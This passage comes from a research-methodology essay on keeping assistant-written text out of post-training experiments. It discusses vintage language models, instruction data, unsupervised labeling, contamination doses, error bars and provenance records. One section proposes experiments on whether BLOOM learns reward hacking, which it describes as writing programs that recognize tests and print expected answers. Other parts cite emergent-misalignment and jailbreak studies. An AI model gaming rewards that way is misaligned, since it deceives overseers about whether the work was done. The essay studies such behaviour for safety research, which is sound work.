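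Training a vintage model is fairly inexpensive. By a common rule, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Talkie therefore needed about 2 × 10²² operations, slightly fewer than one of the models in *Alignment Pretraining*, so repeating the run should cost about $31,000. By the same estimate, TypewriterLM would cost $9,000 and one Ranke model $3,000. Collecting and cleaning the text may well cost more than the training.

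Modern models can influence even that stage. Old books need to be transcribed, and Levine and colleagues found that current vision-language models insert modern facts as they transcribe. Conventional transcription software avoids this but makes many errors. With the same amount of computation, a model trained on its output performed 30 percent as well as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a vintage model of Classical Chinese, used a language model to sort books by date. This adds none of the language model's prose to the corpus, but its mistakes affect which books are included.

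#### Leakage from later text

Dates in library catalogues are unreliable. In an exchange on Hacker News, vintermann and DGoettlich (2025) discuss how this affects Ranke-4B. Its developers drop documents with doubtful dates, use the latest date when a document has several, and check during training that the model learns facts from before the cutoff but not after it.

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to serials catalogued under the year they began. The model probably learned about the 1918 founding of Czechoslovakia from a series on mineral resources that began in 1882. An earlier version probably learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 from the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

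To measure leakage, they asked each model about 1,744 historical events, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged whether the answer added anything correct to the question. Talkie's chat version added something correct for 53.3 percent of the events before its cutoff and 0.9 percent (about 9 events) of those after it. TypewriterLM's larger instruction-tuned version scored 20.3 and 0.6 percent. The score before the cutoff matters as much as the score after it, because a model that knows very little can also show little leakage. A small model called TimeCapsuleLLM leaked nothing, but it also knew only 0.5 percent of the events before its cutoff.

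A model's knowledge of 1964 does no direct harm in a study of AI assistants, but a filter that misses a document from 1964 could also miss one from 2024. The team should therefore ask the model directly about chatbots and compare the probabilities of stock assistant phrases. Willison (2026) reports one encouraging answer in *Introducing talkie*, a blog post with the same title as the announcement. When he asked Talkie for an SVG, a type of computer graphic, of a pelican riding a bicycle, it replied that one "was generated in 1860".

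#### Talkie's web-trained twin

Levine and colleagues also trained a model on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages, using Talkie's architecture and the same amount of computation. The project's Hugging Face page, talkie-lm, offers this model for controlled comparisons. The FineWeb model scores higher than Talkie on average, but removing questions that a person in 1930 couldn't have answered roughly halves the gap. The two models perform similarly on core language understanding and numeracy.

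A team studying post-training can give both models the same examples and rewards and see which traits appear only in the twin. But the twin's training data also covers computers, the civil rights movement and everything else since 1930, so a difference between the two models might not come from assistants. Training a third model on web pages fetched before November 2022 would separate these causes and cost about another $31,000.

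### Testing whether BLOOM exploits flawed rewards

A model exploits a flawed reward when it gets the reward without doing the task, for instance by writing a program that recognizes the tests and prints the expected answers. Current models may do this partly because they have read about powerful AI systems misbehaving, including in published demonstrations with real models, and identify with those systems. One proposed test is to give BLOOM modern assistant fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the idea is right, BLOOM should be unusually bad at exploiting rewards. The person who proposed the test considered the idea unlikely but worth testing.

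A low exploitation rate would be hard to interpret on its own, because BLOOM might be too weak to notice the flaw. As with blackmail, the team should check separately whether the model can find the flaw, by telling it that the tests are flawed and asking it to pass them by any means. Only the exploitation rate for flaws the model can find is relevant to the hypothesis.

People would also have to write the fine-tuning data, since a modern assistant's answers would spoil the test. BLOOM's pretraining text can contaminate it too, because stories about AI takeover, including the one about paperclips, are much older than ChatGPT. In an easier version of the test, the team uses those stories by telling an early chat model that it is GPT-10, a superintelligent system from 2045. If the model then starts to exploit rewards, the older text was enough to cause that behavior, but the team would learn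 little from a negative result.

Reinforcement learning can also produce this behaviour without any text about AI. Agents exploited scoring errors in video games long before language models. If BLOOM exploits the flaw once by chance, the update makes that behaviour more likely. The number of training steps before exploitation becomes common may therefore be more informative than the final rate.

A better design would compare versions of BLOOM with each other. Researchers would continue pretraining three copies of the 7-billion-parameter model, each on a billion tokens. The first copy gets web text from before November 2022, the second gets recent text without pages about AI, and the third gets that same recent text plus reports of AI systems exploiting rewards. All three go through the same post-training on people's answers. By the rule for computation above, the extra pretraining costs less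 than $100 per copy. If the third copy exploits rewards more often than the other two, the reports are responsible. Equal rates would weigh against the hypothesis, though a billion tokens may be too few to change a model's representation of itself.

### Finding instruction data

#### Sets written by people

When data is labeled "human-written", the collection date matters more than the label. Crowd workers paid to write answers have an obvious reason to use a chatbot, so the label needs checking on any dataset collected after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. OpenAssistant Conversations, a well-known volunteer effort, appeared about half a year after that release. A team can search such data for stock assistant phrases, but this only catches careless copying. A stronger safeguard is to have people write in a supervised room without internet access.

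Older data can contain model output too. In the preference data that Anthropic released in 2022, people wrote the opening requests and chose between two answers, but Anthropic's models wrote both answers. SFT on the preferred answers would train a new model to imitate an early assistant. DPO on the pairs would train it to favor whichever of two early-assistant answers people preferred. The safest use of this data is to keep the requests and have people write new answers.

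A small set may be enough. Luo and colleagues trained one version of TypewriterLM on only 1,030 examples. If each answer takes 20 minutes to write and writers earn $15 an hour, a set of that size costs about $5,000.

#### Pairs taken from books

Some books already have the form of requests and answers. Levine and colleagues made pairs from etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias, and collections of poems and fables. A recipe, for example, answers a request for instructions on making the dish. The answers contain nothing from a modern assistant if the team extracts them with simple rules and doesn't have a model rewrite them.

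Luo and colleagues tried to guarantee this for TypewriterLM with a rule about words. For a source passage p, the rule accepts an answer y only if

every word of y is in V(p) ∪ A

where V(p) is the set of words in the passage and A is a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Any number in the answer must also appear in the passage. A program discards answers that break the rule, with some allowance for scanning errors and word endings.

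The rule keeps out modern vocabulary, but it doesn't control which facts an answer includes or in what order. A modern model could write an answer in Victorian words and still open with a direct statement, give three reasons and end with a caution. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem in some dialogues by copying the answers word for word from parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864, but they used only fifteen of these.

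Luo and colleagues used a language model to rank the candidate answers and kept the top 1,000. Claude Opus then wrote an instruction to fit each answer, and people checked the instructions for modern knowledge.

Despite the strict rule, the results are decent. GPT-4o-mini compared TypewriterLM's answers to 376 suitable prompts with those of GPT-1900, whose instruction data came from modern models. The TypewriterLM version trained on the small set won 46.5 percent of comparisons, which is consistent with a tie because the margin of error is about 5 points. A version trained on far more data won 42.0 percent. The comparison is hard to interpret because TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters, while GPT-4o-mini may well prefer the style that GPT-1900 learned from other modern models.

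A model trained on books learns their style along with the task. For Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a historian asked 100 copies of Talkie what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. Some answers named Herbert Hoover as president, but another named Buchanan. The historian thinks the etiquette manuals, one of them from 1859, shifted the chat version towards the Victorian era. The pretraining text could also be responsible, if much of it dates from the nineteenth century. Asking the base model the same question would help distinguish the two explanations.

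The historian suggests post-training the same base model on other kinds of text, such as transcripts of criminal trials. This would be a good control. If a trait appears after training on each of cookbooks, etiquette manuals and court records, it is more likely to come from the training method or the base model than from the texts.

#### Prompts from the base model itself

When old text supplies good answers but no questions, the base model can learn to write the questions. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned TypewriterLM's base model on its 1,000 seed examples in reverse, training it to produce an instruction from an answer. The fine-tuned model then wrote instructions for a large collection of answers from historical text. A language model removed incoherent pairs, leaving 287,860.

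This is a good way to enlarge a small set of instructions, but it also multiplies whatever the seed contains. Claude Opus wrote the seed instructions, so the generator learned from Claude's imitation of people's questions. Having people write the seed would avoid this. At five minutes per question and $15 an hour, 1,000 questions would cost $1,250. The final filter could be a program that checks length, repetition and overlap with the answer, with people inspecting a sample.

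### Choosing a reward

Checks run by a program are the cleanest rewards, and they cover more than mathematics. IFEval uses 25 types of instruction that a program can verify, such as limits on length. Luo and colleagues considered 263 of its 541 prompts suitable for a historical model. Developers already apply RLVR to this skill, as in the precise instruction-following setting of Olmo 3 RL-Zero. However, a vintage model can learn from such rewards only on tasks it sometimes gets right, which rules out most programming for Talkie.

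People can judge everything else. At the earlier estimate of 50 cents per comparison, labels for 5,000 pairs cost $2,500. The team can fine-tune the clean base model on those labels to get a reward model, which then scores as many new answers as training requires. People who have used chatbots for years may have come to prefer their style, so the team should ask them a narrow question, such as which answer follows the instruction more closely.

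#### Labels from the base model's own judgments

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, propose an algorithm that needs no outside labels. Internal coherence maximization (ICM) looks for a set of labels that make sense together according to the base model. For a dataset D of questions x with labels y, the score is

U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D)

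The sum measures how well the model can predict each label after seeing the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as claims that A is better than B and that B is better than A. The weight α starts at 50. Without the I(D) penalty, the search could get a high score by giving every example the same label.

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm builds one up step by step:

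1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model finds most probable, with the labelled examples in the prompt.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U changes by a negative amount Δ, keep it anyway with probability e^(Δ/T).
5. Repeat from step 2, lowering the temperature T as the search goes on. Examples that already have a label can come up again, so early mistakes can be corrected.

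T starts at 10 and drops to about 1.3 after a thousand steps, so the chance of accepting a change that lowers U by 2 falls from 82 percent to 21 percent. Accepting some of these changes lets the search escape from bad early labels.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements. Two compare the harmlessness of lying and honesty, in both orders, and two compare cheating on software tests with writing correct code. Labeling both honesty and correct code as more harmless is consistent, but so is labeling both as less harmless. The first set of labels scores higher only because the model already associates "harmless" with honesty. The algorithm therefore finds a concept the model has learned rather than creating a new one.

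The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 base models after fine-tuning on labels from different sources. The tasks are to judge whether a mathematical solution is correct (GSM8K), whether a claim is true (TruthfulQA), or which of two responses is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca).

| Task | No training | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 78.1% (correct answers) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
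| TruthfulQA | 60% | 92.0% (correct answers) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 65.5% (crowd workers) | 65.2% | 68.0% |

The labels from ICM nearly matched the correct ones and beat those from GPT-4o and the crowd workers. They also worked better than equally inaccurate labels made by adding random errors to the correct ones, probably because ICM's mistakes fit the model's understanding of the task.

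In a larger test, Wen and colleagues used the method to label 5,000 pairs with the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet, trained a reward model on them, and then trained an assistant against it. A separate reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, rated the assistant as good on average as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

#### How clean these labels are

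Llama 3.1 was pretrained after ChatGPT's release, so it may have learned what a helpful and harmless response looks like partly from chatbots' text. This is a concern for a study of assistants, and Wen and colleagues don't address it in their discussion of benchmark contamination. For example, they point out that the data for the Claude assistant wasn't in Claude's pretraining corpus, but the base model could have learned what a good assistant sounds like from many other pages.

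*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the labels to depend on pretraining. It treats coherence as a form of regularization that favours labels that are simple to describe given the pretrained model. The method succeeds when the pretrained model approximates the source of the data well. The paper therefore calls the whole pipeline semi-supervised, even though the search uses no labels.

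Assistants also took part in these experiments directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the reasoning steps behind the correct labels for GSM8K, and a Claude model scored the final assistants. The checking affects the reference used for comparison, and the scoring could favour an assistant that has the same preferences as the judge.

A vintage base model would remove the concern about pretraining, but it may not have the right concepts. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the better poem is always the one that mentions the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. A model trained only on text up to 1930 may similarly have no stable concept of a good chat answer. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei report that ICM labelled moral judgments better than the pretrained and chatbot baselines they tried, but on a vintage model the same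 method would produce labels that reflect the morality of its period.

The model may also find a different concept from the intended one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested related methods on data where something other than truth stood out, such as odd punctuation or a character's approval of one solution. No method performed reliably. When the prompt asked whether political statements were true, most methods sorted the statements by party leaning instead. A vintage judge might similarly reward piety or ornate prose when asked which answer follows an instruction.

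Canavan and colleagues also found that methods perform worse when nearly all the examples have the same correct label. Showing every preference pair in both orders can avoid this, because exactly half of the statements are then true.

A team doesn't need the full algorithm to try this. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested simpler methods on the same datasets in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. In one, the model labels the data, and those labels become the examples in its prompt for the next round. Canavan and colleagues, who call this bootstrapped few-shot prompting, say it produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute. Whichever method a team uses, it should first compare the labels with human verdicts on about 200 pairs. That many pairs gives a margin of error of about 7 points, which is small enough to distinguish a useful judge from random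 guessing.

### Where assistants came back into Talkie

To keep modern influence out of Talkie's post-training, Levine and colleagues avoided existing instruction data, which would have given the model modern knowledge and modern expectations of a chat assistant. They began with SFT on the pairs from old books. Then they generated prompts for tasks such as summarizing a document or continuing a conversation, had Talkie answer them, and trained it by DPO with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. On held-out prompts, the judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they ran another round of SFT on selected conversations between Claude Opus 4.6 and Talkie.

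Because the same judge supplied the labels for training, some of that rise may only reflect a better match with Claude's taste.

The clearest sign of Claude's preferences appeared in the earlier 7-billion-parameter version, which came out of this stage "speaking in listicles", the numbered-list style of web articles. In DPO the judge only chose between answers that Talkie itself had written, so some of those answers must have contained lists, and the judge's labels made them common. The same thing happened with bold headings in the delta learning experiment. Lists would not have surprised anyone in a current model. A vintage model makes the judge's influence visible, which is a good reason to use one even with an imperfect pipeline.

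Claude had a more direct role in the last stage, where it wrote one side of each conversation and so determined what Talkie had to respond to. Levine and colleagues don't say who selected the conversations or who wrote the prompts for the DPO stage. If a modern model did either, it further influenced what Talkie learned.

Talkie's modern knowledge seems to have a different origin, and Levine and colleagues blame their filter for the pretraining text. Asked who was president in 1936, Talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and several New Deal laws, and gave the wrong year for some of the laws. The text of the announcement attributes this answer to the 7-billion-parameter version, but a caption attributes it to the 13-billion-parameter version. The larger version can also give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

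Measurements by Luo and colleagues weakly support that explanation. Between the base and chat versions of Talkie, the share of pre-1931 events the model knew something about rose from 8.8 to 53.3 percent, while the share for later events rose from 0.3 to 0.9 percent. Post-training apparently taught the model to answer questions. If Claude had supplied modern facts, knowledge of later events should have grown faster than knowledge of earlier ones. But the rise for later events is from about 3 events to 9, so chance could easily hide a small contribution from Claude.

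Talkie's chat version hasn't lost its period style altogether. On *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, the base and chat versions scored nearly the same for human authenticity, 32.6 and 32.1, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 27.4 and Kimi K3 scored 24.0. But a model can write convincing period prose and still have learned from Claude when to hedge or decline.

Other vintage projects have also relied on modern models. GPT-1900 was trained on their answers, and Willison writes that the developer of Mr. Chatterbox, a small Victorian model, used them to create its conversations. Ranke-4B may be the exception, since Göttlich, Loibner and Voth write in *History LLMs* that they pretrain and fine-tune it only on texts from before each cutoff. If no modern model wrote the prompts or selected the examples either, it would be the first chat model with a clean pipeline,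 though it has only 4 billion parameters.

Levine and colleagues hope to use vintage base models as judges in future. They planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3 in summer 2026, which might be a better judge than Talkie, but *Chronologic* still tested the 13-billion-parameter version in September. A team doesn't have to wait for that. It can replace each of the assistants in Talkie's post-training now:

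| Stage | Assistant input in Talkie | Replacement | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Possibly a modern model | 1,000 questions written by people, which the base model learns to extend | $1,250 |
| Preference labels | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Program checks where possible, and a reward model trained on 5,000 human comparisons | $2,500 |
| Conversations | Claude Opus 4.6 | People chat with the model for 15 minutes each, 1,000 times | $3,750 |

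The $7,500 total is based on pay of $15 an hour and excludes recruitment, supervision and computing. The resulting model would probably follow instructions less well than Talkie does, because 5,000 human labels cover fewer answers than a judge that can rate every new one. That loss is acceptable in an experiment on what post-training can create, as long as the model can still do the task under study.

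## Controls and reporting when a fully clean pipeline is out of reach

Most teams will keep an ordinary base model and at least some assistant-written data, but they can still find out how much their result depends on assistants. The cheapest checks take only hours. The table ranks five controls by extra cost. The dollar figures rest on the same rough estimates as those for Talkie and exclude the team's time.

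| Control | Extra cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Report the base model's behaviour before training | A few GPU-hours | How the model will respond to training |
| Repeat with base models from unrelated families | At least one training run per family | Assistant text that all the families have in common |
| Cross teachers and judges | Three or more extra runs, plus new answers and labels | Habits common to all the assistants used |
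| Add a known dose of assistant text | About $3,000 for a small model | Larger doses, and other kinds of text |
| Run one small clean replication | About $7,500 in wages, plus training | Behaviour that only larger models show |

### Reporting behaviour before training

A team should test the base model the same way as the trained model and publish both results. Papers often get such baseline comparisons wrong, including in fields outside language model research. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning solves partial differential equations faster than numerical methods. Of these, 60 understated the performance of the numerical methods.

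A base model can also score badly because the test uses an unfamiliar format, as Qwen's base models did when tested with a chat template. Wu and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning that had greatly improved the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B did little for the Instruct version, which had already been trained with a template. The fairest baseline is therefore the base model's score in the best format the team can find, reported next to its score in the format used after training.

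Automatic scoring is another problem. *Position* (2025), a critique of reasoning tests on base models, describes a model that continues a question with a wrong answer and then explains why it is wrong, as a textbook might. A program that checks only the first letter would count this as a failure to reason.

Unfinished sentences avoid some of these problems because both base models and chat models can complete them. For *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) wrote 240 of them to test for misaligned behaviour. One is about what the writer would do after a betrayal.

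Even a good baseline doesn't predict how a model will respond to training, so two studies could report identical baselines and still start from very different models. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo 2 checkpoints that each solved 3.5 percent of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5 percent and the best run from the other reached 55 percent.

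### Repeating with other families

The simplest way to check whether a model's response to a method is specific to that model is to run the method on a second family of base models. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3.1-8B resisted learning to exploit flawed rewards even when researchers primed it to, while Qwen models of similar size did not. A team that tested only one of these families would have drawn the wrong general conclusion.

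Schreiber and Goldstein's results on emergent misalignment show why each family also needs more than one run. They fine-tuned 12 open models from four families on insecure code and on secure code, and counted only the difference between the two. They ran their main tests with two random seeds. With the first seed, 2 of the 12 models were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code than on secure code, and with the second seed, 5 were. Schreiber and Goldstein count only the two models that showed the effect both times, but a team using a single seed could have reported either 2 or 5.

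One of the three inconsistent models was the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1. This is weak evidence that fine-tuning can produce broad misbehaviour in a model with no post-training to undo.

Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek all include recent models that may have trained on much the same assistant text, so a result that holds across all three could still depend on that text. A family with a different history, such as Pythia, is a better second family to test, even if it is weaker.

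### Crossing teachers and judges

The procedure for swapping teachers works here too. Adding the student itself as a teacher helps separate the effect of new content in the answers from the effect of fine-tuning itself, which a team can't do with outside teachers alone. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small instruction-tuned Llama model on harmless questions and answers, which made it comply with far more harmful requests. When they replaced the answers with ones the model had written itself, compliance rose much less. The original increase therefore came mostly from the new content in the answers, and much less from the mechanics of fine-tuning.

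The team should check whether judge models from different developers agree, because a single model can score consistently while repeating the same bias. Schreiber and Goldstein had Claude Haiku 4.5 score 100 sentence completions twice, and it gave the same score 94 percent of the time. Its agreement with GPT-4.1-mini was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

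### Adding a known dose

If a team can't remove assistant text from its base model, it can train another model on more of it and measure what changes. Researchers who study benchmark contamination already do this with test questions.

In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) started from four released base models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion. They continued pretraining two copies of each model on 25 billion tokens. For one copy, they inserted every test item from GSM8K and from MBPP, a set of Python exercises, five times at scattered points in the first 2 billion tokens. They then trained both copies with either SFT or GRPO on the benchmarks' training questions, which contained no test items.

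The contaminated copies' scores jumped at first, but by the end of the 25 billion tokens they were about the same as the clean copies' scores. Post-training brought back a gap of at most about 4 points, and more than 2 points in every reported case except one (the smallest Qwen model after SFT on GSM8K). After SFT, the advantage appeared only on the leaked benchmarks. After GRPO, a smaller advantage also appeared on GSMPlus, which consists of altered GSM8K questions, and on HumanEval, a separate programming test.

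The individual gaps are uncertain. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. If two models each answer about half of them correctly, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of about 3.8 points by the paper's formula. The error bars also leave out variation between training runs. The consistent direction of the gaps across models is better evidence than any single gap.

The experiment shows that testing only the base model can miss contamination that affects the finished model. Contamination can also distort a comparison of methods. If leaked items add 4 points after SFT and 2 after GRPO, SFT looks 2 points better relative to GRPO than it should.

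#### Why one dose is not enough

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set added. Scores hardly changed with up to 10 copies but rose sharply at around 100. For the largest model, 10 copies made up about 0.2 percent of the training tokens, and 100 copies about 2 percent.

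The models' loss on the correct solutions, which measures how poorly they predict that text, was far more sensitive. In almost all the models, a single copy reduced this loss below the level that the researchers' fitted curve gives for unlimited training on clean text. A team that measures only behaviour could therefore miss a small amount of contamination that the model has clearly learned from.

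The amount of contamination can reverse the effect of post-training. SFT on the MATH training set reduced test-set loss for models that had trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set, and increased it for models that had trained on more. The researchers suspect that SFT made the heavily contaminated models forget solutions they had memorized.

#### Using assistant transcripts as the dose

The same design can test whether assistant text in pretraining changes what a post-training method does, but it would need a different training mix. About a quarter of Kocyigit and Yildirim's mix is OpenMath-Instruct, a dataset with solutions written by a chat model. This does little harm in a study of leaked test items, because both copies of the model were trained on it. But if assistant text were the treatment, the control copy would already have been trained on 6.5 billion tokens of it.

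1. Start from a model whose training text ends before ChatGPT's release, such as a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters.
2. Collect questions and answers from forum pages of the same period, and have an assistant answer the same questions at the same length.
3. Continue pretraining copies of the model on 25 billion tokens of old web text. Add no dose to one version. To the others, add either the people's answers or the assistant's, at 0.01, 0.1 or 1 percent of all tokens, within the first 2 billion.
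4. Post-train every version with the new method and with the comparison method, using people's examples or rewards from a program. Dolci-Instruct would give every version a much larger dose of assistant text than the one under study.
5. Measure the trait after the dose, after the remaining web text, and after post-training. Also measure the loss on transcripts the model hasn't seen.

Answers written by people are an essential control, because any transcripts, whoever wrote them, teach a model to answer questions. Only a difference between the results of training on the two sets of answers suggests that the assistant had an influence, and even that difference may arise because the assistant's answers are more accurate. To see whether the model has learned more than the transcripts show, the team can leave all refusals out of the transcripts and then test whether the trained model refuses requests.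 GSMPlus served the same purpose in the original experiment.

Seven versions with three runs each would cost about $7,000 in continued pretraining. With only one dose, the experiment would need nine runs and cost about $3,000. If the method's effect stays the same at every dose, this kind of assistant text, in these amounts, probably doesn't explain the result. The team could also add the dose at the end of pretraining, where invented documents had the largest effect on the base models in *Alignment Pretraining*.

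### A two-by-two design with one clean model

A clean replication can be much smaller than the main study. It only has to repeat one comparison, with a clean base model and people's examples and labels. The result is most useful next to the same comparison on an ordinary model of similar ability. In this invented example, a method is supposed to reduce misbehaviour:

| Base model | Misbehaviour without the method | Misbehaviour with the method | Reduction in points | Relative reduction |
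|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12% | 4% | 8 | 67% |
| Clean | 40% | 36% | 4 | 10% |

The two effects differ by

D = (12 − 4) − (40 − 36) = 4 points

To find the uncertainty, the team can use the formulas that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends. A share p measured on n independent prompts has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The variances of the four cells add up, so the standard error of D is

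SE = √[(0.12 × 0.88 + 0.04 × 0.96 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.36 × 0.64) / n] = √(0.6144 / n)

With 1,000 prompts per cell, the standard error of D is about 2.5 points. The 95 percent interval runs from −0.9 to 8.9, which includes zero, so the two effects may be equal. With 4,000 prompts per cell, the standard error is about 1.2 points and the interval runs from 1.6 to 6.4.

In relative terms, even 1,000 prompts are enough. The logarithm of 12/4 is 1.10 and the logarithm of 40/36 is 0.11. Their difference, 0.99, has a standard error of 0.19, so it is more than five standard errors from zero.

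The right scale depends on the question. A company that deploys the ordinary model wants to know how many failures the method prevents, which is 8 per 100 prompts. A researcher who wants to know whether the method teaches good behaviour should give more weight to the relative reductions. The method removed two thirds of the misbehaviour in a model that had already learned about assistants, but only a tenth in one that hadn't. One might expect this if the method mainly selects a character the model has already learned. The team should choose the scale before it sees the results, so that it can't pick whichever one supports its view.

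#### Prompts that aren't independent

The formula overstates the precision if many prompts are versions of the same question. If the 1,000 prompts were 100 questions with ten paraphrases each, and all paraphrases of a question got the same result, the standard error would be 7.8 points. Miller found that accounting for related questions roughly tripled the standard error on one popular benchmark. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small.

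Using the same prompts in all four cells usually reduces the standard error. The team computes D separately for each prompt and takes the standard error of the average. Some prompts are hard for every model, and the variation this causes cancels within each prompt's D.

#### Variation between training runs

Testing these four trained models on more prompts would measure them more precisely, but it wouldn't show what would happen if the team trained them again. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run with five seeds, and in the most extreme case the model fulfilled 73 percent of harmful requests in one run and 82 percent in another.

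Reinforcement learning results can vary even more. Mao and colleagues did eight random-reward runs from the same OLMo 2 checkpoint, and four finished with scores between 59 and 77.5 percent. The average gain across the eight was 26.8 points from a start of 13.5, so the other four must have gained little or nothing on average. A team with a single run would have been as likely to report a large gain as almost none.

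If σ is the standard deviation between runs, R is the number of runs per cell, and n is the number of prompts per cell, divided among the runs, then

SE² = 0.6144/n + 4σ²/R

Suppose σ is 3 points in every cell. With one run per cell and 4,000 prompts, the standard error is 6.1 points, so the 4-point difference could easily be chance. The team would need 14 runs per cell for the confidence interval around an observed 4-point difference to exclude zero. If σ is only 1 point, two runs per cell are enough. The team should repeat the cheapest cell a few times to get a first estimate of σ before deciding how many prompts to buy.

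Repeating post-training does not capture the randomness of pretraining. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 75 base models the same safety training with two seeds each, and measured how often each finished model failed to refuse harmful requests. Pretraining data explained 49 percent of the variance between models, the individual pretraining run 32 percent, and the post-training seed 19 percent. These percentages are rough, but they mean that two base models pretrained on the same text can differ noticeably.

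Subtracting each base model's own comparison removes some of this variation, but not the differences in how strongly the models respond to the method. A team that tests one ordinary and one clean base model has therefore learned only about those two models. To draw conclusions about clean models in general, it needs several of each kind.

#### Showing that contamination doesn't matter

A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the effects are equal, since the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a stricter method. The team compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and then tests a case with a known difference to check that the measurement can detect it. The team also decides in advance how large a difference must be to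 matter.

Suppose the team sets that limit at 3 points. If D is 0.5 and its standard error, including run-to-run variation, is 1.2, the 95 percent interval runs from −1.9 to 2.9. The whole interval lies within the limit, so the team can say that contamination made no difference that matters for its purpose.

### Keeping a provenance record

Teams should record who or what produced each input while they run the experiment, because it is hard to work out later. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) deliberately trained a small Qwen model on test questions. A standard detection method then scored 91 at telling leaked questions from others, where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. After the model went through 280 steps of reinforcement learning, the method did little better than guessing.

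Researchers can also lose track of where well-known datasets came from. Fraser and colleagues describe the original answers in their two fine-tuning datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, as human-written. Databricks employees did write the answers in Dolly, but an OpenAI model wrote those in Alpaca. Their main finding doesn't depend on this, but in a study of assistant contamination the same mistake would put assistant text in the human control group.

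The record below is for an invented study of whether DPO can teach a model to admit its mistakes.

| Input | Who or what produced it | Assistant involvement | How the team knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Ai2: Olmo 3 7B base, final checkpoint | Yes, reasoning traces and rewritten pages in midtraining | Developer's report and open data |
| Prompts | Four staff members: 3,000 questions | None | Written in a room without internet access |
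| Completions | The starting model, two per prompt | Only through the weights | Saved outputs and settings |
| Preference labels | Qwen3 32B, each pair in both orders | Yes, as judge | Saved verdicts and exact model version |
| Filtering | A script that removes duplicates | None | Published code |
| Test questions | A quiz book from 2019, with objections written by Claude | Yes, half of each test | Saved originals and rewrites |
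| Scores | GPT-4.1, with 200 answers also judged by people | Yes, as judge | Saved scores and exact model version |
| Choice of settings | The team and a coding assistant | Unknown | Nobody kept the chat logs |

"Unknown" is an acceptable entry and much more useful than a blank. The exact version of a judge matters because developers change models without renaming them. The record should also include the system prompt, chat template and evaluation software version. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used evaluation library marked only about 70 percent of MATH's own reference solutions as correct.

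In this study, the starting weights and the labels deserve the most attention. Olmo 3 may already have a habit of admitting mistakes, and Qwen3 32B may favor apologies whether or not they are justified. The team should relabel the same pairs with another judge, which would cost at most a few dollars per hundred pairs. Replacing the starting weights would cost more and is necessary only if the team wants to claim that DPO created the habit.

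### Matching the claim to the evidence

| Level of cleanliness | What the team can claim | What it can't claim |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from a chat model | This training changed this assistant | The same training would work without the assistant's earlier training |
| Ordinary base model, with its earlier behaviour reported | The method added this much to this model | Whatever was there before came from assistants |
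| Several families, with crossed teachers and judges | The effect holds for several current models and doesn't depend on one assistant | The method can create the trait |
| Known dose in a model trained on older text | This kind and amount of assistant text changes the method's effect by this much | A different dose, or assistant text present from the start, would do the same |
| Clean weights, examples and labels | The method can produce the trait without assistants in a model like this one | Assistants explain why current models respond differently |

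The third row is usually enough for a company choosing between two training methods, but a study of whether a method can create a trait needs the last row. One positive result there is valuable even if the model is small and old-fashioned, but a negative result means little until the team has shown that the model is capable of the behaviour.

### Objections to clean experiments

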